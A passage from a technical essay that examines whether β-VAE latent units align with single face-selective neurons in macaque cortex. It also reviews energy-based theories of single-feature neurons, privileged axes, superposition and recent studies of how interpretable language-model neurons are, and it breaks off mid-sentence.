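An autoencoder consists of two networks trained together. The encoder turns a picture into a short list of numbers, and the decoder redraws the picture from that list. Each number is the activity of one latent unit. In a variational autoencoder (VAE), the encoder gives each latent unit a mean, μ, and a standard deviation, σ. For each unit, the decoder receives a random value drawn from the bell curve these define, so it has to redraw the picture from noisy values.

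Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017), in *β-VAE*, added one adjustable number, β, to the training objective. For each picture x, training maximises

E[log p(x|z)] − β × KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

Here z is the list of latent values, and q(z|x) is the distribution they are drawn from for picture x. The first term is the log probability that the decoder assigns to the original picture, averaged over the noise. It rises as the reconstruction improves.

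The second term is a penalty. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q(z|x) is from p(z), a fixed distribution in which every unit independently follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For one unit, it is

½(μ² + σ² − ln σ² − 1)

A unit with μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every picture incurs no penalty, but it also gives the decoder no information. If μ is 1 for some face, the penalty is 0.82 nats when σ is 0.5 and 2.31 nats when σ is 0.1 (a nat is about 1.44 bits). More precise information therefore incurs a larger penalty, which is multiplied by β. The network is an ordinary VAE when β = 1. When β = 4, the same precision has to improve the reconstruction four times as much to offset the penalty.

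### Why a larger β tends to separate features

A heavy penalty on passing on information makes the network use its limited capacity for whatever improves the picture most. Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, demonstrated this with pictures of simple white shapes. They gave a network the true properties of each shape and gradually raised the amount of information it could pass on. At about 3 nats it passed on only position, because a shape drawn a few pixels out of place matches the original very badly. It had added size by about 7 nats, the kind of shape by 15 and rotation by 24.

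This explains which features the network encodes, but not why each should get a unit to itself. The usual explanation is that the noise in each unit is independent of the noise in the others. Suppose that a reconstruction is more sensitive to face width than to eyebrow height, so that noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 in width does as much damage as noise of 0.5 in eyebrow height. If each feature has its own unit, the encoder can set the noise to exactly those levels. Counting only the logarithm, which dominates the penalty when σ is small, the two units cost

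ln(1/0.1) + ln(1/0.5) ≈ 3.0 nats

Now rotate the code by 45 degrees, so that both units carry an equal mixture of the two features. Noise in either unit affects width, so both units have to be fairly precise. For the same total damage, each needs a standard deviation of about 0.139, and the cost is

2 × ln(1/0.139) ≈ 3.9 nats

The rotated code reconstructs the face equally well, but its penalty is almost one nat larger, and the objective multiplies that difference by β. Training therefore favors keeping the features in separate units.

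If the two features affected the picture equally, rotating the axes would not increase the training loss, so training would not favor one set of axes over another. A β-VAE therefore separates features because they differ in how much they change the pixels, regardless of whether people have a word for them. Burgess and colleagues expect such features to seem qualitatively different to people, which is plausible but not guaranteed.

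Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, showed that without the restriction to independent noise, the objective has the same value for every rotation of the latent units. The restriction pushes the decoder towards directions that are locally orthogonal, much like principal components. This is the "accident" in the title, because programmers had adopted the restriction to make the computation easier. In the paper's example, a rotated unit encodes 0.75 × azimuth (the direction the head faces) + 0.25 × skin brightness + 0.61 × hair length, a mixture with no obvious meaning.

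A model needs some built-in preference of this kind, because the pictures alone do not determine the right rotation. The preference in a β-VAE is also unreliable. *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation* (Allen, 2024) derives conditions under which each unit controls one independent factor, and shows that training encourages these conditions only on average over the range of values that the noise covers. A larger β widens that range. In Allen's experiments with simple shapes, disentanglement broadly increased with β when the noise was independent across units, but showed no clear trend when the noise in different units could be correlated.

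A large β makes the network discard fine detail, which blurs its images, but the units often become easier to describe. When the 2017 paper applied a β-VAE to photographs of celebrities, separate units controlled azimuth, emotion and hairstyle. An ordinary VAE mixed azimuth with emotion, gender and the presence of glasses.

### Training and choosing the networks

Higgins and colleagues compared the model's units with existing recordings of 159 AM neurons responding to 2,100 photographs of faces. They counted spikes from 50 to 350 milliseconds after each picture appeared, so their counts mix the different axes that *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex* found early and late in the response.

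They trained 400 β-VAEs on mirror images of the same kind of photographs, using 40 values of β between 0.5 and 20 and ten random starting points for each. Every network began with 50 latent units, of which 10 to 50 still carried information after training, depending on β.

To find the most disentangled networks, Higgins and colleagues used a score from *Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning* (2019). The score compares networks trained with the same β from different starting points. It is based on the assumption that well-disentangled networks learn the same units, apart from their order and sign and the occasional missing unit, whereas each entangled network learns a different mixture. The score requires no labels, and they calculated it without neural data. The 51 networks they kept were all among the most disentangled 15 percent.

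The team compared the β-VAE with an ordinary VAE and a plain autoencoder, which has neither the noise nor the penalty. Both had the same architecture as the β-VAE. The team also tested the active appearance model, principal component analysis, independent component analysis (a related method that seeks statistically independent directions) and two networks trained to identify faces. One of these, VGG-Face, was trained on 982,803 photographs of 2,622 people. The other used the β-VAE's encoder and was trained to tell the 2,100 photographs apart.

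The team selected each kind of network by how well it performed its own training task, so it chose autoencoders for accurate reconstruction and β-VAEs for disentanglement. This is a sensible way to get good examples of each kind, but it favours the β-VAE in a test of alignment. An ordinary VAE is a β-VAE with β = 1, but the team did not select the ordinary VAEs for disentanglement, so part of the difference between the two in the results may come from the selection.

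### The alignment score

The alignment score measures whether one model unit is enough to predict a neuron's responses. For each neuron, Higgins and colleagues fitted a lasso regression, which predicts firing from a weighted sum of the model's units and sets weights to zero unless they help enough. Let R1, R2 and so on up to RD be the sizes of a neuron's weights on the D units. Dividing each by their total gives its share of the weight:

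pd = Rd / (R1 + R2 + … + RD)

The entropy of these shares measures how evenly the weight is spread:

H = −(p1 logD p1 + p2 logD p2 + … + pD logD pD)

The logarithm has base D, so H runs from 0 to 1, and the neuron's score is 1 − H. With four units, for example:

| Shares of the weight | 1 − H |
|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.32 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0 |

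In the third row, H is −(0.7 × log4 0.7 + 3 × 0.1 × log4 0.1), or about 0.68. That neuron has most of its weight on one unit, yet it scores lower than the neuron in the second row, whose weight is split equally between two. Weights of exactly zero raise the score at least as much as a single dominant weight does.

The score also depends on the number of units. Higgins and colleagues set the activity of uninformative units to zero but apparently still counted them in D. If a β-VAE has 50 units and only 11 carry information, a neuron that weights all 11 equally scores 0.39 instead of 0. That would inflate the scores of networks with many silent units, which a high β tends to produce. As a partial check, the team tested random models with the same sparseness as the β-VAEs. These scored significantly lower, so silent units cannot account for the whole result.

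A model's overall score is an average over neurons, with each neuron counted in proportion to the total size of its weights. If one neuron has 90 percent of the total weight and scores 0.8, and another has 10 percent and scores 0.2, the overall score is 0.74, although the simple average is 0.5. Neurons that the model cannot predict at all do not affect the score. A high score therefore means that the neurons the model explains tend to match single units, but the model may fail to predict many other neurons.

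### How well the units matched the neurons

To set a standard for good alignment, Higgins and colleagues drew 50 random subsets of 10 to 50 neurons and scored each subset as if it were a model of all 159. Every sampled neuron could match itself, but the subsets still scored below 1 because several neurons often had similar tuning. The β-VAEs scored about as high as the neuron subsets, with no significant difference (p = 0.43).

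The β-VAEs also had significantly higher scores than every competing model, including the active appearance model. A simpler measure gave the same ranking, with the β-VAE highest. It divided each neuron's strongest correlation with any unit by the sum of its correlations with all the units. Different neurons also tended to match different units, so the result did not come from many neurons sharing one feature, such as overall brightness. The broad pattern held for 62 faces that were not in the networks' training data.

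Some of the p-values are extremely small, around 10⁻⁴² for the comparison with the active appearance model. The tests treated each trained network or version of a model as one observation, so the p-values show that training more networks would probably give the same ranking. They are much weaker evidence that the ranking would hold in other neurons or monkeys, since the data came from one face patch in two animals.

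Across all 400 β-VAEs, the disentanglement score correlated with alignment at 0.96. Part of this must come from β itself, which affects both. But the relationship also held among networks with the same β, which differed mainly in their random starting point. I find this more convincing than the comparison with other kinds of model, because these networks shared an architecture, an objective and a set of training pictures.

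The comparison with face-recognition networks is less informative. VGG-Face was trained on unrelated photographs, while the β-VAEs were trained on mirror images of nearly the same faces the monkeys saw. The smaller classifier was trained on the same photographs as the β-VAEs, but with only one picture of each person, shifted by a few pixels to make extra examples. It could therefore succeed by memorising pictures rather than learning to recognise people.

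Higgins and colleagues suggest that the visual system may learn by optimising something like the β-VAE objective, which needs no labels. The match between neurons and model units is consistent with this idea, but two systems can develop similar features in different ways. The recordings came from adult monkeys, so they do not show how the neurons acquired their tuning.

### The control with mixed neurons

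The team also calculated alignment with artificial neurons, each a weighted mixture of all 159 real ones. The β-VAEs' scores fell almost to the level of the random models. Higgins and colleagues concluded that the latent units match individual neurons rather than linear combinations of neurons.

The ideal version of this control would rotate the population's responses. *Convex Efficient Coding* (2026) notes that a rotation scrambles the neurons' tuning curves but preserves the similarities between the population's responses to different pictures. If alignment fell after a rotation, it would have to be because the directions of the individual neurons' axes had changed.

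Instead of using a rotation, Higgins and colleagues mixed the real neurons' firing with weights drawn at random from a bell curve, with the minus signs removed. They scaled the weights for each artificial neuron to add up to 1. No artificial neuron could therefore subtract one real neuron's firing from another's. Each was a weighted average of the whole population, and such averages resemble each other.

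Two uncorrelated neurons, A and B, with equal variance show the difference:

| Type of mixing | First mixture | Second mixture | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 0.71A + 0.71B | 0.71A − 0.71B | 0 |
| Positive weights that add up to 1 | 0.7A + 0.3B | 0.4A + 0.6B | 0.84 |

The paper does not discuss this problem, but its size can be calculated from how the team drew the weights. If the 159 real neurons were uncorrelated with each other, two artificial neurons would have an expected correlation of about 0.64. If the real neurons had an average correlation of only 0.05, the expected correlation between artificial neurons would rise to about 0.94, and they would largely be copies of one signal.

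Averaging can also reduce noise. The real neurons were recorded one after another, so their noise was independent and mostly cancels in a mixture, while shared tuning does not. With less noise, the lasso can keep small weights that it would have set to zero for a single neuron. More non-zero weights lower the alignment score, which could therefore fall even if the real neurons' axes had no special relation to the β-VAE's units.

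Higgins and colleagues also ran the regressions differently for the artificial neurons, using three rounds of cross-validation instead of ten and not setting uninformative units to zero. They explain that zeroing these units would in this case have affected the sparsity of the weights, which the alignment score measures.

The drop in the score is weak evidence that the real neurons are aligned, though none of this shows that they are unaligned. A cleaner control would rotate the informative units of the β-VAE among themselves and leave the neurons alone. This would change neither the information the units carry nor the noise in the neurons. If almost every random rotation lowered the score, the original axes would be special. The comparison between β-VAEs with the same β comes closest to this control, although those networks may also differ in the information they carry.

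### Faces from twelve neurons

The team also used the matching to reconstruct faces from few neurons. They paired each informative unit of a β-VAE with a different neuron, choosing the set of pairs with the best overall correlation. They then used linear regression to predict each unit's activity from its neuron alone, and passed the predictions to the β-VAE's decoder. This required 12 neurons for the network with the best disentanglement score, compared with 27 for the ordinary VAE and 30 for the plain autoencoder.

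The procedure assigns one neuron to every informative unit, so a network with 27 such units uses 27 neurons, even if fewer would be enough. The difference in these numbers therefore doesn't show that the β-VAE extracts more than twice as much from each neuron. The more interesting result is that 12 predictions, each from a single noisy neuron, were enough for a picture about as good as those from the larger sets.

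The team asked 300 people to rank the three reconstructions of each of 57 new faces by their resemblance to the original. The autoencoder's reconstructions ranked below the others, but those of the β-VAE and the ordinary VAE did not differ significantly. Higgins and colleagues nevertheless say in a summary on DeepMind's website that the β-VAE's reconstructions were more accurate and of better visual quality than those of "the alternative deep generative models".

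The β-VAE's advantage was clearer on a numerical measure that compared the activity of each model's units, as predicted from single neurons, with their true activity. The predictions were closer for the β-VAE than for the other models, although the difference from the autoencoder (p = 0.02, one-sided test) would not have met the threshold of 0.01 that the team used elsewhere. Because the measure covers only each model's own units, a model with few units could do well while leaving out much of what distinguishes one face from another.

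Chang and Tsao had tested how often a reconstruction could be used to identify the right face among 40. The rankings of the three networks' pictures do not measure this either, so the 12-neuron reconstructions are not a more efficient version of the earlier ones from 205 neurons.

### How much of the code the units capture

The β-VAE the team examined in detail had only 11 informative units, far too few to describe every difference between faces. Higgins and colleagues attribute this to the small number of training pictures, since β-VAEs are usually trained on closer to a million. With a more suitable set of faces, they found at least twice as many informative units. The additional units might match other AM neurons, but the team did not compare them with the recordings.

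The meaning of the 11 units is also not obvious. The team showed 300 people how a face changed as the value of one unit rose or fell, and asked them to choose a description from 17 options, such as "age", "eye distance" and "none of the above". On average, 32 percent of participants chose the most popular label for a unit, compared with about 12 percent expected by chance. Agreement ranged from 70.5 percent for the clearest unit to 10.9 percent for the least clear, which is no better than chance. It exceeded 30 percent for six of the 11.

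Some of the disagreement was between closely related labels, such as hair density and hair length, or eye distance and eye size. A unit could be quite coherent without fitting either label exactly. Other units combined less similar properties, such as age and hair density. The paper describes neuron 117 as sensitive to gender and neuron 136 as sensitive to a smile, which are the labels people chose most often for the matching units. These labels don't rule out that the neuron responds to something else that changes with the unit.

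In a 2020 preprint, Higgins and colleagues called the neural code "semantically interpretable at the single-unit level". In the published paper, they wrote more cautiously that the matching units "appear to be largely semantically meaningful". The survey supports this description for about half of the units.

A more serious limit is that single β-VAE units explained much less of most neurons' responses than all 50 dimensions of the active appearance model did together. A single unit explained more than half as much variance as the 50 dimensions in only about 10 percent of neurons, or roughly 16 of the 159. Comparing one unit with 50 dimensions is a demanding test, but if a neuron's axis coincided with one unit, that unit should capture nearly everything a linear model can predict about the neuron.

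A neuron can have a high alignment score even when the β-VAE explains little of its variance. Suppose the active appearance model explains 40 percent of a neuron's variance, one β-VAE unit explains 10 percent, and the other β-VAE units explain nothing. The lasso puts all the weight on that one unit, so the neuron gets the maximum score of 1. But three quarters of its predictable variance depends on features that the β-VAE has not learned. If a larger β-VAE learned those features as separate units, the same neuron might turn out to mix several of them.

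The results therefore support the fairly narrow claim that, among the few features these β-VAEs learned, AM neurons tend to weight one much more than the others, and that about a tenth of the neurons match a single unit well. This is some evidence for axis alignment, and more than the 2017 experiment could provide, but it does not justify the statement on DeepMind's website that "the visual brain can be understood at a single-neuron level".

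### Related tests in other data

Waidmann and colleagues found that more than half of AM neurons were selective for the eye region. This seems to conflict with matching these neurons to units for age, gender or face shape, which change the whole face.

Both descriptions could apply to the same neuron. In photographs of real people, the eyes and brows vary with gender, so a neuron that responds only to brow shape would also correlate with a "gender" unit. An experimenter could distinguish the two descriptions by changing the eye region along the β-VAE's axis while keeping the rest of the face the same, then doing the reverse. The two groups also used different pictures, with Waidmann and colleagues using mainly monkey faces.

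*Unveiling Secrets of Brain Function With Generative Modeling* (2024) applied essentially the same alignment score to neurons in MT, an area of the monkey's brain that processes motion. It measured a latent unit's importance by how much the predictions of a neuron's responses depended on it, rather than by lasso weights. A hierarchical VAE, which arranges its latent units in several levels, had higher alignment than an ordinary VAE at almost every value of β, and the arrangement of the units mattered more than β did. So alignment between neurons and latent units is not confined to faces, but a large β may not be the best way to achieve it.

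In humans, Soulos and Isik (2024), in *Disentangled deep generative models reveal coding principles of the human face processing network*, used a relative of the β-VAE with 24 latent units. They agreed on labels for 16 of these, including smile, skin tone and head rotation. They then used the units to predict fMRI responses from four people who had each seen about 8,000 faces. The disentangled network predicted responses in two face-selective areas about as well as an ordinary VAE, and both did better than VGG-Face.

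The similar performance of the two VAEs does not count against alignment. Their latent spaces had similar geometry, and rotating a latent space does not change how well a linear regression can predict from it. Each fMRI measurement also pools the activity of many neurons, which would hide any match between single neurons and single units. A stronger objection to the idea of a fully interpretable code is that some of the eight unlabeled units also predicted brain responses and carried information about identity.

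*Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) looks for interpretable features in combinations of neurons in macaque IT cortex. It reports clusters of responses to faces, round objects, characters and keyboard keys. Combining a neuron with another tended to improve interpretability most for the neurons that were hardest to interpret individually. This suggests that some meaningful features lie along directions in neural activity that don't align with any single neuron. However, the recordings covered many kinds of objects, and a feature such as "face" is much coarser than the differences between faces that Higgins and colleagues studied.

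### Separate subspaces without aligned neurons

A brain could keep different features apart without giving any of them a neuron of its own. Take two neurons with these responses:

rJ = 20 + 3 × width + 3 × eye distance

rK = 20 + 3 × width − 3 × eye distance

Each neuron weights the two features equally, so its alignment score for a model with one unit per feature is 0. But the sum of the two firing rates depends only on width, and the difference depends only on eye distance. The two features therefore change the population's activity in orthogonal directions, and a later brain area could read either one without interference from the other.

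Higgins, Racanière and Rezende later described disentangling in similar terms in *Symmetry-Based Representations for Artificial and Biological General Intelligence* (2022). They contrast exemplar coding, which discards the ways an object can vary, with axis coding, in which each kind of change in the object produces a corresponding change in the representation. They require each subspace to respond to only one kind of change. Their example is a neuron that tracks a single feature, but the requirement applies to subspaces and is still met if the neurons within the population are rotated.

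Good evidence supports this weaker kind of separation. In macaque IT cortex, the directions that encode an object's identity overlap less with those that encode other properties than they do in V4, an earlier area. Rotating the directions in which the recorded activity varies between objects towards those in which it varies within each object makes identity much harder to decode, even when the activity's other statistics are left intact.

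The artificial networks that best matched 12 sets of neural, fMRI and behavioural data from monkeys and humans tended to keep an object's pose, the camera's viewpoint, the lighting and the background in separate subspaces. Discarding this information predicted a good match less consistently, and for pose and viewpoint it did not predict one at all. This is a correlation across networks, so it does not prove that separating these factors makes a network resemble the brain. It also does not show whether single neurons align with single properties, because the measure of separation is the same whether each neuron carries one property or the population is rotated so that every neuron carries several.

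## What the findings imply about single-unit features in artificial networks

A brain or a network can keep its features distinct without dedicating a unit to any of them. Single-unit features therefore need a separate explanation, which the data alone cannot provide.

### Why the data do not pick out the units

Suppose that two independent features of a face each follow a bell curve with the same variance. The probability of a face then depends only on its distance from the average, and a plot of many faces forms a round cloud. Turning the axes by any angle gives two new features, each a mixture of the old ones, which are also independent bell curves with the same variance, so the faces give no reason to prefer one pair over the other.

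Features with other distributions can leave a visible trace. If both are spread evenly between −1 and 1, the faces fill a square, and its sides show which way the original axes ran. But a curved transformation can remove even this trace:

1. Replace each value with the bell-curve value of the same rank. A value of 0.5 is higher than 75 percent of the values between −1 and 1, so it becomes 0.67, which is higher than 75 percent of a standard bell curve.
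2. The faces now form a round cloud. Rotate it by 45 degrees.
3. Reverse the first step, so that each value returns to the range from −1 to 1.

This moves a face from (0.5, 0) to (0.37, 0.37). The two new features are again independent and fill the same square, but each depends on both original features.

Francesco Locatello and colleagues proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018) that any set of two or more independent, continuous features has infinitely many alternatives that mix those features and could have produced exactly the same pictures. A network that learns only from pictures therefore has no information to distinguish the original features from the alternatives, and if its units match one set, they mix the other. As *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out,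 this remains true with infinite data, but the theorem covers arbitrary data and does not account for any special structure that real data may have. Single-unit features are therefore possible, but only with further assumptions about the model and the data, such as the independent noise in a β-VAE.

### The energy cost of mixing features

Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, take their assumptions from biology. Firing rates cannot be negative, and firing uses energy.

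Let two neurons encode two independent features, e1 and e2, each spread evenly between −1 and 1. Each feature then has a variance of 1/3. If each neuron takes one feature, it needs a constant of 1 to keep its rate from falling below zero:

r1 = e1 + 1

r2 = e2 + 1

Whittington and colleagues measure energy by the mean squared firing rate, which is the variance plus the square of the mean. The energy is 1/3 + 1 = 4/3 for each neuron and 8/3 for the two together.

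Now rotate the code by 45 degrees:

r1 = (e1 + e2)/√2 + √2

r2 = (e1 − e2)/√2 + √2

The variance of each neuron is still 1/3. But e1 + e2 can fall as low as −2, so the constant has to be √2, which raises the total to 2 × (1/3 + 2) = 14/3. The rotated neurons use 75 percent more energy to carry the same information. For a rotation by any angle θ, the total is 8/3 + 2|sin 2θ|, so even a five-degree rotation adds 13 percent.

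The limit at zero is essential because if rates could be negative, the neurons would need no constants, and the total would be 2/3 at every angle. The shape of the data matters too. A round cloud extends equally far in every direction, so all rotations would need the same constants and give the same total.

Whittington and colleagues proved that, for any number of independent features that have the same limits, the most energy-efficient linear code gives each neuron at most one feature. In simulations, they imposed the same constraints on artificial networks by using rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero when their input is negative, and by penalizing activity and connection weight size. Small linear networks learned single-feature units only when all the constraints were present. When the inputs were nonlinear functions of the features, units in the early layers of a deep network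 mixed the features, and units in the later layers separated them.

The argument is weaker for nonlinear codes, as Whittington and colleagues acknowledge in a corrected version of the paper. They had extended the proof to networks that receive only mixtures of the features, and Jacob Zavatone-Veth noticed an error in the extension. The corrected theorem requires the code to be linear, and a counterexample shows why. Call the two rotated features u = (e1 + e2)/√2 and v = (e1 − e2)/√2. One neuron fires in proportion to u when u is positive, a second in proportion to −u when u is negative, and two more do the same for v. Subtracting the second neuron's rate from the first recovers u. No constants are necessary, and the total energy is 2/3, compared with 4/3 for the best linear code with the same read-out weights. (The linear figure is half of 8/3 because larger read-out weights allow weaker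 firing.)

Every neuron in this code mixes both features. Four neurons that split e1 and e2 in the same way would also use an energy of 2/3, so mixing and alignment use the same energy once two neurons can share a ramp. This affects how well the theorem applies to face cells, because the ramps in the middle patches resemble the linear code, whereas the sparse AM cells, with their thresholds, are closer to half a ramp.

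Whittington and colleagues also say their principles explain Chang and Tsao's 2017 results, although that experiment demonstrated axis coding and not alignment.

### Why the joint range matters more than independence

Real features are rarely independent. In *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024) derived the exact condition under which the most energy-efficient linear code gives each neuron a single feature. The condition depends mainly on which extreme combinations of features occur. A neuron that adds two features needs a large constant to keep its activity nonnegative only if both features can be very low at once.

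The same calculation for three sets of faces illustrates this. In all three, the features are uncorrelated, range from −1 to 1 and fill the shape evenly:

| Where the faces lie | Energy with one feature per neuron | Energy after a 45-degree rotation |
|---|---|---|
| A square, including all four corners | 2.67 | 4.67 |
| A disc of radius 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| A diamond, with its points on the axes | 2.33 | 1.33 |

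Removing the extreme combinations of two features, which are the corners of the square, first reduces the advantage of single-feature neurons and eventually makes mixed neurons better. Correlation matters much less. If all four extreme combinations occur, single-feature neurons are the best code unless the features are perfectly correlated. In one of Dorrell and colleagues' tests, removing a single data point changed the best code from single-feature neurons to mixed ones.

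The pattern also held in nonlinear networks, which the theorem does not cover. In one task, a network had to report which region of an image contained a lit pixel and where in that region the pixel was. Removing the extreme combinations of the two answers caused much more mixing than making the answers equally dependent while keeping those combinations.

Dorrell and colleagues use the theory to reconcile two experiments on grid cells, neurons that fire when an animal is at any of several regularly spaced locations. In one experiment, rewards appeared only in fixed places, and the cells' firing patterns became distorted towards them. In the other, rewards were sometimes scattered at random, so that every combination of reward and position was possible, and the cells continued to encode position alone. A simulated network kept reward and position in separate units until rewards were fixed in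 every room.

For faces, the theory gives only a weak reason to expect alignment. Features that follow bell curves rarely reach two extremes at once. The theorem requires perfect reconstruction, which makes one very unusual face as important as a thousand ordinary ones. But Dorrell and colleagues found that a network allowed to make small errors ignores points with very low probability. The coordinates of Chang and Tsao's synthetic faces follow bell curves, so their distribution is much closer to the disc than to the square.

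The same work gives a reason to doubt apparent mixing. If an experimenter leaves out a feature that is correlated with the measured ones, a neuron tuned only to that feature will seem to respond to several of the measured ones. A face cell that appears to combine six coordinates of the active appearance model could be such a neuron.

### Axes shared between brains and networks

Another way to test whether units matter is to compare two systems without naming any features. If the axes of individual units were arbitrary, two brains could carry the same information along different axes. *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks* (Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) found that axes were consistent between individuals, between artificial networks with different designs and training goals, and between brains and networks trained on the same kind of input.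 No one had given the networks labels for these axes, so the axes don't just reflect how people describe pictures.

*Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks* (Srivastava, Williams and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the axes help a network classify images. The researchers trained 180 image classifiers, also rewarding each one either for matching the units in one layer of a reference network or for differing from them. For every layer, the networks rewarded for matching were more accurate than those rewarded for differing, and the gap was larger in deeper layers.

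Comparing networks rewarded for matching a trained network's units with networks rewarded for differing from them doesn't isolate the effect of the axes. Matching the units also guides a network toward useful features, and having to differ from them puts a network at a disadvantage. A better comparison would reward some networks for matching a randomly rotated copy of the trained network's layer, which contains the same information along different axes.

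*Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) offers a mathematical reason for shared axes. It distinguishes weak alignment, in which a linear map plus a constant converts one network's activity into the other's, from strong alignment, in which individual units match one to one, apart from their scale. Weak alignment normally allows one network's units to be rotated relative to the other's. Yamins and Nayebi proved that such rotation is impossible if two successive layers are weakly aligned and the networks really use the nonlinearity between them.

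The proof relies on the bend in a ReLU's response. Suppose two networks represent the same quantities, p and q, before the nonlinearity. One unit in the first network receives p, so its output bends where p = 0. The second network is rotated by 45 degrees, so its units' outputs bend where p + q = 0 or p − q = 0. No weighted sum of these outputs has a bend along p = 0. Therefore, if the next layers use these outputs and are weakly aligned, the units cannot have been rotated.

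The theorem also gives a minimum for how many units must match. If a layer has 1,000 units and no network of that design can solve the task with fewer than 600, then at least 60 percent match. Harder tasks therefore produce more agreement. A second theorem assumes only weak alignment in the final layer and shows that the earlier layers also match, with rare exceptions, provided that the networks contain no redundant units.

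It is not known whether brains or trained networks are close enough to minimal. Yamins and Nayebi expect the share of necessary units to be moderate or high in practice, but they have not measured it. A more basic limit here is that two networks can have matching units without those units having simple meanings. Both might contain a unit for wide faces with close-set eyes. Under the theorem, that would be perfect strong alignment, although each unit mixes two features that people name separately.

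The theorem also applies to only some parts of a transformer, the design behind current language models. Each block contains a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a layer of units with a nonlinearity. Researchers usually call these units the model's neurons. The block adds its results to the residual stream, a list of numbers that passes from block to block. The theorem extends to MLP neurons but not to the residual stream, because no nonlinearity acts on the stream's individual numbers.

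Specialised units can nevertheless appear where the theorem does not predict them. Robinson and Bonner (2025, *What governs the emergence of brain-like specialized neurons in artificial neural networks?*) predicted one person's fMRI responses to photographs from the outputs of several image networks, using only the most useful units. They repeated the analysis after randomly rotating the outputs. In some transformers, a small set of the original units predicted the responses much better than an equally small set of rotated ones, although these outputs had not passed through a nonlinearity. The effect also varied between networks with the same design but different training. One explanation is that common training algorithms keep a separate running record for each weight, so learning treats the network's own axes differently from rotated ones.

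### Superposition

All these arguments assume that a network has enough units for each feature to have its own. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks often need to store more features than they have units, and they do so by giving each feature a direction across units that it shares with other features.

Three features can fit into two units if their directions are 120 degrees apart:

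| Feature | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 |

If only A is present, with a strength of 1, the units' activity is (1, 0). The dot product of this activity with each feature's direction is 1 for A and −0.5 for B and C. A ReLU sets the two negative values to zero, which leaves only A, at its correct strength. If A and B are both present with a strength of 1, the activity is (0.5, 0.87), and the dot products are 0.5 for A and B and −1 for C. After the ReLU, A and B are each at half their true strength.

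Superposition therefore works well only for sparse features, those that are usually absent and seldom occur together. A network with thousands of units can fit in far more directions that are nearly orthogonal, with little interference between any two. The drawback is that units become polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. In the table, Unit 1 responds to all three features. Anthropic (2023) cited a unit in the image network InceptionV1 that responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars, and concluded that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding.

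Researchers therefore began to train sparse autoencoders, which re-express a network's activity as a much longer list of rarely active features. Many researchers still regard neurons as polysemantic. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) starts from this view and argues that superposition also adds interference to a network's connections, because features that never occur together can still have strong weights between them.

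### New evidence on the neurons of language models

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues that researchers, himself included, had misread the best-known examples of superposition. He had helped find a circuit in InceptionV1 in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog units so that later units could recover it. When he re-examined the circuit, he found that no later unit reads that combination.

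He also retrained InceptionV1 with newer design features that help deep layers learn, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost no units in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100 percent were in the retrained version. When he trained smaller versions, their units covered broader concepts, such as cars in general instead of particular kinds of car, and did not combine unrelated things. This is a good argument against superposition in that network, since a shortage of units should cause it.

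For language models, the evidence is more preliminary. Cammarata audited neurons in Qwen3-32B, treating each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". He estimates that roughly 90 percent of poles have one main job, about 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. He thinks much apparent polysemanticity comes from neurons that extend an existing job. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy" and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

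Cammarata himself says that the 90 percent figure depends on how far down the range of activation one looks and on what counts as a feature. The number of features per face cell also depends on what counts as a feature. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now attributes the cat-and-car unit's responses to a V shape common to both. That may be right, but an observer who is free to search for a common property will often find one. A stronger test would be to show the network V shapes without cats or cars, and cats and cars without the V.

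The same summary reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objects that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of how the best models work inside. Hilton's point could hold even if Cammarata is right about neurons, because knowing what each part does does not explain how millions of parts work together.

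Goodfire followed the essay with more systematic measurements in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token (a word or part of one) to a few of many groups of neurons. Setting the weakest 92.2 percent of the selected groups' activations to zero raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9 percent. Most neurons had either a single role or one that mattered far more than the others. Given a written description of a neuron, another model could tell passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95 percent accuracy. This test is fairly easy, because random text seldom has much to do with the description. In a harder test, a model used the description to simulate a neuron's strong activations token by token, which repaired 73 percent of the repairable damage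 from removing the neuron.

Tigges and colleagues conclude that neurons have a small number of roles, and they accept that some are polysemantic. Unlike the accuracy of a linear decoder, their sparsity result is also evidence that the original axes are special. Rotating a layer in which a few neurons are strongly active would usually spread the activity over many units. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, had already found that a model's computations can be described as sparsely with MLP neurons as with the features of a sparse autoencoder. But a rarely active neuron can still have several unrelated roles.

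The sparsity figure comes from one model. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 open models need per token if their error may rise by the same 2.9 percent. In the four families of ordinary models, without experts, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number:

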